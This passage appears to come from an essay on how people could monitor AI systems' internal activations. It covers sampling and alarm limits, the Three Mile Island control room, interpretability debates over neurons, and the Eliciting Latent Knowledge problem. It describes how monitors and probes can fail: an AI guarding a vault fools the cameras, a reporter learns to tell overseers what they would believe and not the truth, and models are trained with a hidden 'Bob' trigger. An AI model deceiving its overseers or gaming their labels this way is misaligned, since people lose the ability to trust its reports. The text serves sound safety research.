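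People who use these maps can reply that they only want suggestions, which they then check against the full activations. They can also reduce the distortion by starting from a sensible arrangement of the points instead of a random one, which Kobak and Linderman showed in 2021 helps both methods keep more of the large-scale layout. Listing the distances between concepts avoids distortion entirely, but the list is only practical for small sets, since four concepts need six numbers and 1,000 need 499,500.

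### More than anyone can read

Even at 200 words per token, a verbaliser's descriptions of a 10,000-token transcript would total two million words, which would take 133 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Those descriptions would cover only one layer of the model, which might have 60.

Looking at the raw activations is no quicker. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a language model needs at each token to keep its loss, a measure of prediction error, from rising by more than 2.9 percent. A neuron here is a unit in the network's hidden layers, and its activation is one number. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. The largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons, 21.5 percent against 37.9, but it had 36 times as many in total. Over a 10,000-token transcript, the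 largest model would have almost three billion activations that matter to its predictions.

Any usable display has to leave out nearly all of this, and the rule for choosing what to show determines which problems people can find. Suppose a model represents something worrying during 20 of the 10,000 tokens. A random sample of 50 tokens, the number Anthropic used to look for evaluation awareness, has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 1,500 tokens. An overview that averages scores across all the tokens could also miss the problem, because a score that jumped from 0 to 1 for those 20 tokens would raise the average by only 0.002.

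An alarm that checks every token could catch the event, provided someone had thought to build an alarm for it. But covering many kinds of events takes many alarms. Two hundred alarms that each go off falsely once in 1,000 hours produce a false alarm every five hours on average, and a real fault may set off dozens at once.

### The control room at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water pour out. A light on the control panel showed only whether an electrical signal was being sent to the valve. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. More than two hours passed before someone suspected the valve and closed a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

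The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water could have alerted the operators to the valve that was stuck open, but they were on the back of the control panel. No instrument measured the water level in the core. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. They thought the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply.

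The operators had the readings they needed to detect the steam. Water boils at about 342°C at 15 megapascals, roughly the plant's normal pressure, but at about 286°C at 7 megapascals. Coolant at 290°C would be about 52 degrees below boiling at normal pressure but already boiling at 7 megapascals. The control room showed temperature and pressure on separate gauges, so an operator had to look up the boiling point and subtract the coolant temperature from it while the alarms were sounding.

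Ecological interface design, which the human-factors researchers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, moves this kind of work onto the screen. Designers first analyse a plant's purpose, the physical laws that govern it and the equipment it uses. They then draw the relationships between measurements as well as the measurements themselves. A screen for the reactor could plot temperature and pressure as a dot beside the curve at which water boils. The dot would have crossed the curve early in the accident even if nobody had foreseen a stuck valve with a misleading light, so designers using this approach have less need to anticipate each fault. After the accident, US regulators required plants to install direct indicators of valve position and instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling. In a 2002 review, Vicente concluded that ecological displays can improve on conventional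 ones, especially for complex tasks, though he had helped to invent the method.

The approach works best where designers know the laws in advance. Nobody has found anything like a boiling curve for a language model's activations, but many AI tasks have constraints that a display could show. For the agent that ordered safety vests, a screen could plot the cost against the £500 limit. The cost would have to come from the supplier's invoice, because the agent's own total of £480 was out of date and plotting it would have been as misleading as the valve light.

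### Things without a name

Designers of a reactor display can list the quantities that matter, but nobody has such a list for a neural network. Even a verbaliser can describe only what its vocabulary can express. How much these displays leave out depends on how much of a network's activity existing methods can account for, and in autumn 2026 researchers' estimates of that differed by a factor of thousands.

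The pessimistic view starts with neurons that seem to have no single meaning, such as one in an image classifier that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers then need a second network to unpack them, such as the sparse autoencoder that Tiwari and colleagues used. Early autoencoders lost a great deal in the process. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's version usually left it performing like a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

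In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence. According to an account of the debate, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that start detecting things associated with what they first detected. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent.

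Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 percent of these halves had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were still unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and models contributed to the difference, but so did judgement, because the new figure depends on what counts as one job.

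In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a related model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, using these predictions in place of its real activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching it off.

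Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John, so a display that used the description would not have shown that the neuron adds the name.

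The objections are about how much this explains. Jacob Hilton, who worked with Cammarata on the CoinRun study and is now at the Alignment Research Center, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. That figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. A researcher can know what each neuron does and still not understand how the neurons work together. If a decision depends on 20 neurons and each description has a 90 percent chance of being right, there is only a 12 percent chance that all 20 are right, assuming the errors are independent. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, which makes understanding the combinations look less hopeless.

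There is also a dispute about how much of the network the evidence covers. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts of the model called experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. But inneratom-ai points out that they left one always-on expert untouched, and that the share of neurons kept is about 18 percent when it is included. The rise in loss may also matter more than it seems. Early scaling studies found that doubling training compute cuts a model's loss by roughly 3 to 4 percent. If that holds here, the rise undoes most of the gain from a doubling. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but thinks at least some of them probably do.

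Some older evidence conflicts with Cammarata's, but it comes from AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on single neurons captured less of what AlexNet did than explanations based on combinations. This result may not apply to current models, because Cammarata found that the late layers of another early classifier were also hard to interpret but became almost fully interpretable after ordinary improvements to its design. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a language model's behaviour requires no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features.

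On balance, the new results make it much more plausible that people can name the parts of a network. They are weaker evidence that people can follow what the parts do together, which an operator would need to do to predict the system. The two largest industry teams have stopped making complete understanding their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar one at Anthropic. Lindsey gives urgency as a reason, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down and safety teams need ways to monitor it now.

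Neurons partly avoid the vocabulary problem, because a network has them whether or not anyone has labelled anything. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. An operator's screen could show an unnamed pattern, for example as "unidentified, also active before the last three emergency stops", with images from those occasions. The operator would not know what the robot had represented but would have a reason to slow it down.

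### The diamond in the vault

A readout could describe a whole network in plain words and still be false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explain why with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will record after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence that leads the predictor to forecast video of the diamond in its place.

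The search might select actions that let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The owner would see a diamond in the video. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor may well have to represent both the theft and the picture, so its activations could contain the fact the owner needs.

The owner can try to get it out by training a reporter, a readout that takes the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for thousands of examples. Two different reporters would learn to give those answers. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers are identical as long as the people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them. Their answers differ when the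 picture is in front of the camera, where the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

Labelling mistakes make this worse. If a trick fools the labellers in 10 of 1,000 training examples, a perfect translator scores 990 and a perfect simulator scores 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

The same thing could happen in the warehouse. People labelling the robot's camera footage would mark the aisle as empty if boxes hid the worker completely, even if the depth sensor had detected a boot under a shelf. A probe trained on their labels could learn to predict what someone watching the footage would think. It would then mark the aisle as empty when the operator couldn't see the worker and needed the information from the depth sensor.

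Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several possible solutions and describe a case in which each would fail. People could use AI assistants to label harder examples, but they might still miss some tricks. Training could penalise complicated reporters, which would help if translating is simpler than simulating a person. But translating could be more complicated if the predictor represents the world very differently from a person. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes for further proposals, none of them a complete solution.

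Another approach needs no human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues fitted a probe to pairs of opposite statements. They required only that its probabilities for the two statements add up to about 1 and not both be near 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. But in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that many properties other than truth meet these conditions. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the probe could track Alice's opinion instead. The beliefs of a person watching the vault would also meet the conditions.

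Experiments in which researchers know the correct answers are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When tested on harder questions than it was trained on, their best probe closed 75 percent of the gap between its performance with and without "Bob". However, people can check the answers to the questions these models were trained to get wrong, and the vault is worrying because people can't check what the model reports about it.

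The Alignment Research Center later proposed a less demanding method, mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether the forecast of a safe-looking diamond has the same internal causes as it did in cases that people trust. Mallen and colleagues had some success with a simple version on their altered models, but nobody has shown that the method would catch every such trick. An alarm would show only that the picture on the screen had an unusual cause, so someone would still have to open the vault to check whether the diamond was there.
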